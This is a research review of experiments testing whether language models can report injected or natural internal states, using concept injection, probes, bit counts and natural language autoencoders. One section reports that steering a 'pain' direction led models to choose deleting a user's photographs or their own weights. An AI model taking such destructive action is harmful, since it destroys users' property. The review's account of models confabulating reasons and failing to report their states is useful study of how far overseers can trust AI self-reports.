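Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Models usually denied detecting weak injections, while very strong injections made the concept dominate the response or garbled it. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial itself. With the "ocean" vector active, the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

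If those successes were the only times Opus said yes, its yes-or-no answers carried about 0.11 bits out of 1. Naming the concept can convey more, because picking one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits. A model that named the right word 20% of the time and otherwise said no would convey about 1.1 bits about which word it was. But the vector was still active while Opus answered, and such vectors make models talk about the planted concept whatever the question, so the 1.1 bits may reflect this effect as well as any access to an earlier state. Lindsey likewise considers it unsurprising that the model can name the concept once it has noticed an injection, and finds the noticing more interesting.

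Planting a concept could also have led Opus to claim a detection as an excuse to mention that concept. To test this, Lindsey told Opus to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated word into a model's activations while it read a sentence. When asked, the models could often name the injected word and copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten what they read. Lindsey also instructed models to think about a word while copying a sentence, and their activations moved toward that word, but this experiment measures control over a state rather than the ability to report it.

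In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. Models usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into the activations before the inserted word, Opus 4.1 became more likely to answer that the word was intentional, and sometimes gave a made-up reason. Injecting the concept after the inserted word had no similar effect, so the answer depended on stored activations from before the word appeared. The claim of intent was still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word. A report can therefore depend on the internal state and be wrong about how that state arose.

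### Removing the concept before asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the injected vector before asking the model about it, so that the vector could not act directly on the answer. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model with public weights. They added the vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, and kept the resulting keys and values. They then asked, in a second message, whether the model detected an injected thought. The wording was identical with and without an injection, so only the stored keys and values could cause a difference in the answers.

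Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supplied the words "The answer is" and recorded the probability of "yes" as the next token. Their detection rates average this probability over nine concepts and describe the model's actual output. They tried four descriptions of the experiment, each with either no background document or one of five.

One description of the experiment correctly said that the researchers inject concepts into the model's activations. With that description but no document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Adding a document that explained how keys and values carry earlier states forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If half the trials have an injection, the document increases the information the answer carries about whether a concept was injected from roughly a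 ten-thousandth of a bit to 0.21 bits. The document changed neither the vocabulary nor the injected vector, so neither explains why the model reported so little without it.

The document's content mattered for that description, since texts of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less. But with a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed especially salient, accuracy was 68% without a document and 84% with a page of meaningless Latin filler. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying internal states, but they did not test this.

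The experimenters also asked the model which concept they had planted. It had to answer with a number from a shuffled, numbered list of cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming, music and "no injection". For the accurate description, the mutual information between the planted concept and the model's choice was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document about introspection. The highest value in any of the 24 conditions, 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, came from a poetic description with a question about whether anything was "echoing", combined with the text about human introspection.

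Pearson-Vogel and colleagues calculated these three figures from logit lens readings at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's spoken answer, and the information dropped sharply in the last two layers. They also discarded the probability on "no injection" before calculating, so a model that would nearly always have chosen that option could still score well.

With the accurate description and the document about introspection, the correct concept received about 30% of the remaining probability on average, compared with 11% for random guessing. Results varied widely by concept. Programming received 99.7% when it was the planted concept, and bread only 0.2%. But programming was also a common wrong answer, with 43% of the probability across all trials, so the answer "programming" is weaker evidence of what was planted than the 99.7% suggests. Love is stronger evidence because it received 39% when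 planted but under 5% overall.

Better detection of an injected concept did not always come with better identification of it. Across the 24 conditions, those with better detection tended to have more information about the concept, but in the conditions with the most information, the yes-or-no answers about whether anything had been injected were at chance. Two larger models showed no significant relationship between detection and identification. The highest identification values were 0.92 bits for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5-72B, both read at layer 78 of 80.

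The document about introspection also backfired on Llama-3.3-70B, which then said yes 97% of the time without an injection and about 73% of the time with one. These answers are less accurate than guessing, but they still carry about 0.09 bits of information about whether there was an injection, because a reader who knew the pattern could treat "yes" as weak evidence against one.

### A general push toward "yes"

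Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post describing tests on 14 open models, argues that counting answers can hide a real shift in the logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Raising the logit of "yes" by 4 relative to that of "no" increases a 0.01% probability of "yes" to only about 0.5%, but a 20% probability to 93%. A question whose answer is clearly no can therefore seem unaffected even when its logits have shifted as much as those for the question about injection.

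When the post compared scores directly, injections shifted answers to "Did you detect an injected thought?" and to questions like "Is the Earth flat?" toward "yes" by the same amount on average, though individual models differed widely in both directions. The size of the shift depended mainly on how confident the model was beforehand, and strong preferences for either answer tended to weaken. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift toward "yes" accounted for the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but noted that much larger models may not have this problem.

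A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that the post's vectors stayed active during the answer, which adds noise and makes it impossible to tell whether the model is naming a concept or being pushed to say it. The team's paper answers the objection about scores more directly. The researchers replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size and asked the same questions about injection, so the starting probabilities were the same. Random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

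This rules out the idea that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The effect could still come from a general loss of confidence, because meaningful vectors may disrupt a model more than random ones do. Answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection. Some of the measured detection could therefore be ordinary uncertainty.

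Asking a question that can't be answered "yes" or "no" avoids most of this problem, because a bias toward "yes" doesn't favor the correct answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed models ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one and asked which it was. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, but some combinations of concept, layer and injection strength reached 100% over 50 trials, enough to convey the full 3.32 bits needed to identify one sentence out of ten.

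Those perfect scores are the best of many combinations, and the ones that Hahami and colleagues list come from injections at layers 0, 1 and 2. A vector added that early acts much like a change to the input words, so the model may be locating a sentence that its later layers process as unusual. Its answer would then contain real information about its activations but give little evidence about whether it can report the results of its own reasoning.

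### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported between 4% and 54% of injections but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

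When Qwen claimed a detection and named a specific wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words instead of words related to the planted concept. If a model says "apple" whatever the researchers inject, the word carries no information about the injection, though the preceding "yes" may carry some. A user reading "Yes, I detect a thought about apples" could not tell which part is based on the activations and which is confabulated.

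Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change detection and naming separately. In one test, they changed the model's earlier acknowledgment from "Ok." to "Bread." when bread was the planted concept. This improved naming more than detection. In another, they switched the vector off before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also came later in the response than wrong ones, possibly because the active vector takes time to override the model's default guess.

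One proposed explanation is that models detect that something is unusual and find a name for it by other means. *Introspection or entropy?* supports the claim about detection with a mismatch test. Models were asked whether they detected a thought about oceans while either oceans or an unrelated concept, such as masquerades, was injected. None of the 14 models said yes significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

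At many layers, Qwen with an injected concept was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injection more often than it gave either of those answers, so they still count the effect as real at those layers.

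The layer-62 readings are harder to explain unless the model has some access to content, because no vector was active when it chose from the list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the planted concept may persist in the stored keys and values without the model recognizing it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, but point out that a lingering bias toward saying "love" would not produce the right digit from a shuffled list, so later processing must at least read the concept and match it to an option.

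This concession matters a great deal if the question is whether the model recognizes its own state as such. It doesn't change the bit count, but it limits what we can conclude from the result about unprompted reports, because matching a stored concept against nine suggestions is much easier than noticing the concept and finding a word for it.

### Strange prompts and strange activations

Singh and colleagues agree that the text can't reveal an injection, but they question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which they told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

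Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could both distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but they often described the obsessive prompts as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, they still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama tended to answer that someone had altered its activations, and Qwen that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

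Pearson-Vogel and colleagues respond that a strange prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses one with an injection may have access to its internal state and be wrong only about the cause. They add that a signal showing only that something was irregular couldn't identify which of nine concepts was injected, and that the layer-62 readings contained at least 0.52 bits about the concept in every condition. They did not test whether their model can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

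Singh's result is probably a smaller problem for human readers than it first appears. Anyone with the transcript can see an instruction to be obsessed with bread and ignore a claim of injection that follows it. If the prompt looks ordinary, the same claim may still be informative. The confusion would matter much more to someone who relied on the report to learn where the irregularity came from, as an investigator might after a model behaves badly.

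### How a planted vector becomes an answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They used transcoders, which are trained to replace the model's feed-forward networks and break the networks' computation into simpler features. Some features in later layers, called gates, push the model toward answering "No" by default. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, each sensitive to certain directions, and these reduce the gates' activity.

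To confirm the gates' role, Macar and colleagues took runs with an injected concept and reset up to 200 gates to their values from runs without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model claim an injection up to 25% of the time. Resetting the gates affected naming less. When the researchers began the answer with a claim of detection, the model named the planted concept 58% of the time with the gates intact and 46% with them reset. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that detecting and naming rely on largely different processes.

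Macar and colleagues also have evidence against a single direction that makes models answer yes. They subtracted one easily detected concept vector from another, then injected the difference and its opposite separately. For 23% of the pairs, both triggered detection, which could not happen if a single direction determined the answer.

The ability to detect an injection depends on training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers carried almost no information. The researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of its training. It first distinguished injected trials from ordinary ones after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

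But training can also reduce detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Permanently adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts outside the vector's training set, with no false positives. Evidently, much of the information was present and usable, but the model's default "No" kept it from being reported.

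Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, studied attention heads instead. They put ten labeled tokens in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label or say "none", and they scored only its first output token, so it could not learn from its own earlier words. The three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, the weakest model's answers carried at least 0.57 bits about the position and the strongest model's at least 1.3, out of a possible 3.32. Unlike the layer-62 figures, these describe the model's output. They are also favorable, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier tests.

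They found a group of 32 middle-layer heads that influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two later heads that influenced which position it reported. They then copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different position. The model named the position from the later heads' run about 38% to 40% of the time, and the position from the middle-layer heads' run 3% to 5% of the time.

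For concepts that the models located well, the injected changes in the keys and values were only slightly larger than for other concepts, but they were much better aligned with the directions that the middle-layer heads read. A large change can therefore go unreported if it lies in a direction those heads barely read.

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that disabling whole attention layers had little effect on detection. Their results probably differ from Zou's because the tasks differ. Zou's models had to bring information forward from an earlier token, which only attention can do. The attention heads that carried planted concepts into reports in Anthropic's J-space experiments had to do the same. In Lindsey's setup, the vector is also present where the answer begins, so the feed-forward layers can respond to it there.

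### What the bit counts measure

The table converts detection rates into bits, assuming that half of all trials have an injection. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Opus figure counts a detection only if the model also names the concept correctly, the Qwen and Llama figures are average next-token probabilities, and the Gemma figures come from graded responses.

| Model and condition | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | Bits in the yes-or-no answer |
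|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best layer and strength | 20% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, accurate description, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | about 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, accurate description, document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, accurate description, document on introspection | about 73% | 97% | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.28 |

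All of these figures are far below the 1 bit that a single "yes" or "no" can hold, so the capacity of words does not limit them. They also depend on the list, the prompt and the strength of the injection, all of which the experimenters chose, so they don't estimate the most a model could report. A list of nine concepts can yield at most 3.17 bits, even from a model with perfect access to its activations, whereas naming one of Lederman and Mahowald's 821 concepts could yield 9.7.

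Each bit count taken from an answer is a lower bound on the model's access to the information in that experiment, by the data processing inequality. A low count may only mean that the prompt failed to draw it out. The layer-62 figures are lower bounds on what that layer contained, but they don't show that the same number of bits reached the words.

The experiments also make reporting unusually easy. The planted state is a familiar concept that usually has a one-word name, the vector can be much stronger than a passing thought, and the prompt generally tells the model what to look for. An ordinary self-report has to describe unplanted states that may have no name, and often how one led to another. Lindsey cautions that models never encounter injections in training and that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions. A bit count from these experiments is a lower bound on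 access to one planted label, not on what a model can report about the states behind an ordinary answer.

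## Information that is present in the activations but missing from the answer

When a model wrongly answers a yes-or-no question about its own activations, either the activations didn't contain the answer or the model failed to report it. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled examples to read one fact from the activations. If a probe can read the fact but the model still answers wrongly, the limited capacity of words can't be the cause, because one token is enough to say yes or no.

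The comparison is less informative when the prompt also reveals the fact. In a test from *Structured but Silent* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B sorted queries by the capabilities needed to answer them. Probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of queries, compared with 68.0% for the model. But the probes had learned the labeling scheme in training, while the model had to infer it from four examples, so the model's unfamiliarity with the categories may explain part of the gap. Changing the activations directly is a better test because the prompt contains no trace of the change.

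### A change that eight models could not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models while they processed questions from standard benchmarks, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. The models had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and the study collected more than 78,000 measurements. Most of the alterations scaled or removed part of the computation rather than adding a concept.

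Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Over 11,216 pairs of trials with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.5007. The models said "yes" only 0.14 percentage points more often when there was an alteration, so each answer conveyed less than a thousandth of a bit about whether there was one. The difference reversed when Ferrara counted unreadable replies as "no" instead of discarding them.

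This precise result covers only those two models. The test of all eight had 508 usable pairs, with no more than 94 from any one model, so it could have missed a modest ability in one of the others. A further test on three models altered attention heads and other components at layers ranging from 8 to 31, and the answers were again close to chance.

Linear probes detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. By Fano's inequality, the probes' guesses carried at least 0.75 and 0.19 bits, respectively. At later layers, the probes made no errors on 48 test examples. However, each probe read an average of the activations over the whole prompt, while a model begins its answer from the last position. The probes therefore show that the information was somewhere in the activations, but not that it had reached the last position.

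### What the controls ruled out

Three controls test other explanations for a correct report:

- **Sham trials** repeat the question with no alteration, so a model that always answers "yes" scores at chance. Ferrara ran these for all eight models.
- **Impact-matched perturbations** are random changes scaled to disturb the next-token probabilities as much as the targeted alteration does. They test whether a model has noticed the particular change or only some damage. The match succeeded for Qwen2.5-7B, but the random change was about 40% too disruptive for Mistral-7B. For the other six models, Ferrara fixed the size of the random change without matching its effect.
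- **A text-only observer** is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text. A report that does no better than the observer's guess could come from reading the text. Ferrara planned to use the best of three observers but ran only the weakest. When the question came before any output, that observer had nothing to read except the prompt.

The incomplete controls do little to weaken the negative result, because if a model's reports don't distinguish altered trials from sham trials, there is no success that needs another explanation. The controls matter more for another result. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 7% of trials with the targeted alteration and 5% of sham trials, but on 38% of trials with the random perturbation. If half the trials were shams and half had the random perturbation, its yes-or-no answers would each carry an average of about 0.13 bits about the type of trial,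 slightly more than Claude Opus 4.1's answers did in Lindsey's experiment.

Ferrara interprets this pattern as a response to disturbance in general. The random perturbation was not impact-matched in GLM-4-9B, so it may have been much more disruptive than the targeted alterations. Even so, changing that model's activations could still affect its answers. The null result applies to the targeted alterations, not to every possible change.

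### A signal in the confidence but not in the answer

Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on all 190 scorable trials in the eight-model test, so its answers carried no information about whether there was an alteration. But it also had to state its confidence, which averaged 0.62 with an alteration and 0.86 without one. Using this confidence to detect alterations gave an AUROC of 0.647. Some of the information had therefore reached the text, but in the stated confidence, which a reader would not normally check. This AUROC was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for multiple comparisons.

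Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how a model can always give the same answer and still have the relevant information. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model said "yes" to all 1,200. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 0.89. The model always favored "yes" but tended to favor it more strongly when the conclusion was valid, so subtracting one fixed number from the gap raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

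Villuri and colleagues call this miscalibration, and distinguish it from concealment, in which a probe can read the fact but the scores for the answer tokens don't reflect it. Moving a threshold can fix miscalibration but not concealment. If neither the probe nor the scores reveal the fact, these methods have nothing to recover.

Their task tested logic rather than introspection, but miscalibration could also explain Qwen2.5-7B's constant "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes "gate" features that push Gemma 3 27B toward "No" by default, and these would have much the same effect. Ferrara graded the models' written answers, not the scores of the "yes" and "no" tokens, so we can't tell from the study whether a different threshold would have revealed a signal.

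### Finding which sentence was altered

The model had to name which of nine sentences had been altered, a choice that carries 3.17 bits of information. Rubin and colleagues trained their probe on the activations at the last position of the prompt, from which the model answers. Because OLMo 3 32B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, they could track both the probe and the answer as the model learned.

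| Stage of training | Injection layer | Probe accuracy | Model accuracy | Minimum bits in the probe's guess | Minimum bits in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Fano's inequality gives the minimum number of bits. At 8.4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through the first stage of training, the probe could read the location almost perfectly while the model was guessing. A model at that stage probably can't follow the question, so the early gap may reflect poor language skills more than poor access to its own state. The probe also learned from 288 labeled examples, while the model had none.

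The last row is harder to explain in that way, because the released model understood the question well enough to reach 89.6% when the injection was at layer 0. Its accuracy fell by far more than the probe's when the injection moved to layer 6. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 because it gave the released model its best score, so 89.6% is a favorable figure, but 37.7% doesn't mean that the model is generally poor at locating changes.

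The probe also scored 37.2% on the network before any training, compared with 11.3% when it learned from shuffled labels. A separate test used three networks with random weights, a stronger injection and no question in the prompt. Probes found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time right after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Attention carries traces of the change forward even when its weights are random. When the researchers blocked attention to the altered sentence, the traces disappeared.

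### What a probe can establish

A probe's accuracy sets a lower limit on how much information the activations contain, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The untrained networks show this, because they had not learned to use any information. The same vector can hold different amounts of usable information for the probe and for the model's later layers, and only the probe was trained on labels for that exact question.

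*Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that a probe can rely on something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for grammatical categories may mostly recognize individual words and get the categories as a by-product. A probe can also miss information that is present. When Rubin and colleagues removed the sentence numbers from the text, probes trained on numbered lists did no better than chance, although the activations may still have contained information about the altered sentence in another form.

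Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model has worked out from what it is going to say. They gave seven models math problems, many with missing or contradictory information. They trained one probe to predict from the activations whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the model would call it solvable. The two probes used different directions. When a model made up a solution to an unsolvable problem, the direction for what it would say shifted more than the direction for solvability. Warning the model that a problem might be unsolvable also mainly changed what it would say.

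These results resemble the gap in the injection experiments, but the solvability probe was trained on the correct answers in the dataset, not on the models' own judgments. The probe may combine clues that a model never combined. In that case, the model had not computed that the problem was unsolvable, so it had nothing to report. Showing that changing a state changes the model's behavior would be better evidence that the model uses that state.

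### A planted state that changed choices but not reports

Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg identified a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. When they amplified it, fine-tuned models more often chose to delete a user's photographs or their own weights. To test whether models could report this state, Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added the direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models answered neutral questions, then asked them to choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional change and nothing.

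The text-only control was stricter than in the earlier study. The injection altered the models' answers to the neutral questions, which could reveal the injected state, so Ferrara asked for each report twice from the same transcript, once with the direction re-applied to the earlier text and once without it. For the 7B and 8B models, across all three emotions, only 2 of 12,960 pairs had a report that was right with the direction but not without it. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

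A probe at the last position before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. The activations where the model began its report therefore contained at least 0.87 bits about which of the two was present. With training, most of the models learned to report the state almost perfectly, so the task was possible for them.

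The state also affected what the models did. With the pain direction added, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials. It did so in 16% to 29% of trials with the sadness direction added and in none with no direction added. The order of the options may partly explain these rates. In a related test with the pain direction, the model chose deletion 92% of the time when that option came first and 16% when it came second. Still, the model responded to the added direction, which a probe alone could not show.

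Miscalibration doesn't seem to explain the missing reports. For the 7B and 8B models, Ferrara also measured the probability of every answer option. In Qwen2.5-7B, planting calm or the ocean raised the probability of the matching option more than that of the others, though rarely enough to change the answer. Planting pain had no such effect in either model. This fits what Villuri and colleagues call concealment.

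A habit of denying feelings doesn't fully explain the result either. Ferrara tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained further to remove such denials. Under one wording it reported "a pattern with no emotional character" at least 90% of the time, with or without an injection, and it still didn't name pain.

Asking while the injection was still active did not help much. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength they often wrote distressed prose, and Llama named pain in 38% of its reports. But Llama also found pain 38% of the time when Ferrara asked about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so the injection was affecting whatever it wrote. An unaltered model that read the altered models' answers recognized pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the configuration, so the text carried information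 about the state that was missing from the models' descriptions of themselves.

The researchers chose the label "pain" for the direction, which also responds to descriptions of other people's pain. A model might therefore be correct to say that it isn't in pain, but it would still have failed to report that anything had changed.

### Ratings that follow the question

Injected states are artificial, so *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. The researchers trained probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was, then had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each hold 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They put the question to a copy of the model so that it would not affect the rest of the conversation.

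The ratings were almost unrelated to the probe's reading of the model's previous reply. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, that reading explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, while a reading taken at the start of the answer to the rating question explained 13.6%. The rating question also shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so the emotional wording was not responsible.

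The question put the model into a new state at the position from which it answered, and the rating followed that state rather than the original one. The model could still have read the original state through the stored keys and values, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did. The closer match after the question may be partly circular, because the probe is then applied to the same computation that produces the rating and may pick up the rating itself.

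Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings therefore depended on internal states, but not very specifically. A rating matched its own probe better than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Specificity did not improve with model size.

The ratings also used little of the available capacity. A digit from 0 to 9 can carry 3.32 bits, but the models' most likely digits had an average entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state, so on average they could not have conveyed much more than 1 bit of information.

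### Access is a tighter limit than bandwidth

Answering the questions in the injection experiments required at most a few bits, and the answers could carry that many. In several cases, probes recovered most of those bits from the activations, while the answers contained few or none. The tighter limit was therefore access, meaning how much of its state the model can put into words. A larger vocabulary or a longer answer would not by itself have supplied the missing information.

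Information in the activations can fail to reach the answer at different points, and someone who reads only the answer can't tell where it failed. In Villuri's example, the information reached the scores of the answer tokens and was lost only when the model turned those scores into a word. In the pain study, it reached the position of the report but didn't raise the score of the right word.

For short questions about honesty, the evidence suggests that the main obstacle is the model's limited access to the information in its activations. Text capacity would be the main obstacle to a complete report of the model's internal state, which needs far more bits than a short text can hold.

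### Why some studies find reports and others do not

Model size can explain at most part of the difference between Ferrara's null results and the successful injection experiments. The August study tested models only up to 15 billion parameters, while the successes include Claude models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. But Zou and colleagues found that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters could locate injections well above chance, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B failed to report pain.

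The prompt also affects what a model reports. In the August study, Ferrara required models to reply only with a structured data object, and some replies were unreadable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document on introspection to the prompt, and without it their result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would have looked much like Ferrara's.

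The studies also differ in what kind of change they made to the model and where they made it. A vector for "bread" adds a familiar concept, whereas weakening an attention head adds no concept that the model could name. Rubin's results show that the injection layer can matter a lot even when the model, prompt and strength stay the same. Several of the successful studies also searched for favorable layers, strengths or concepts, while Ferrara's pooled figures include settings where models did badly. An average near chance is compatible with good performance in a few conditions.

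Finally, the studies measured different things. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the probability of "yes", which can rise substantially without changing the most likely answer. Ferrara's main tests counted only the models' written answers. Asking where an injection occurred also avoids a default "no", which may be why small models located injections better than they detected them.

These differences make the results compatible, but no experiment has varied them one at a time on the same model. Qwen2.5-32B would be a good candidate because it is closely related to the Coder model that could report injections with a suitable prompt. In the pain study, all 17,640 of the unmodified model's main reports were that nothing had changed. Ferrara did not measure the probabilities of the model's answer options, so a signal too weak to change the answer could have gone unnoticed.

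It is also unclear why the ocean and calm left traces in Qwen2.5-7B's answer probabilities but pain did not. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the injection signal weakened in the last layers, but a probe could still identify the planted state at Llama's last layer with 99.5% accuracy. Information that a probe can read at that layer may still be in a form that the model's final step doesn't turn into the right word.

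## Translating activations into text with a second trained model

If a model's answer leaves out a fact that a probe can read from its activations, that fact might still be easy to put into words. Researchers can test this by training a second model to describe the first model's activations. These descriptions are not self-reports, because a different network writes them, so the first model's tendency to answer "no" can't keep a fact out of them.

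### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an input and one that rebuilds it from the compressed version. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a passage of English as the compressed version. They made two copies of the model they wanted to study, the target, and left the target unchanged.

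The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt includes a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's input vector with a residual stream vector from one layer and one token position of the target. The verbalizer then writes a description. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, but not the original vector, and outputs a vector.

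Both copies are trained to reduce the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer vector as input. The researchers therefore first give snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5, ask what a language model reading each one would be "thinking about", and fine-tune both copies on the answers. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of these answers. In early runs without this warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

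The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of training time adds roughly the same amount to the score.

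### How many bits buy how much variance

Anthropic's released recipe for Qwen2.5-7B limits each description to 150 tokens. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the method on that model and recovered about 75% of the variance in its activations. If the descriptions are about as predictable as ordinary prose, at 3.7 bits per token, 150 tokens carry about 555 bits, or about 1% of the 57,344 bits that the activation vector's 3,584 numbers nominally occupy.

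About 555 bits can reduce the squared error to a quarter of its original size, which is one achievable point in rate-distortion theory. A better code might need fewer bits. If the 3,584 numbers were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the same accuracy would take 1 bit per number, or 3,584 bits. But 150 tokens can carry only about 2,600 bits, even at the maximum of about 17 bits per token for Qwen's vocabulary. The activations must therefore be much more compressible than a vector of such independent numbers, perhaps because much of their variance lies in relatively few directions.

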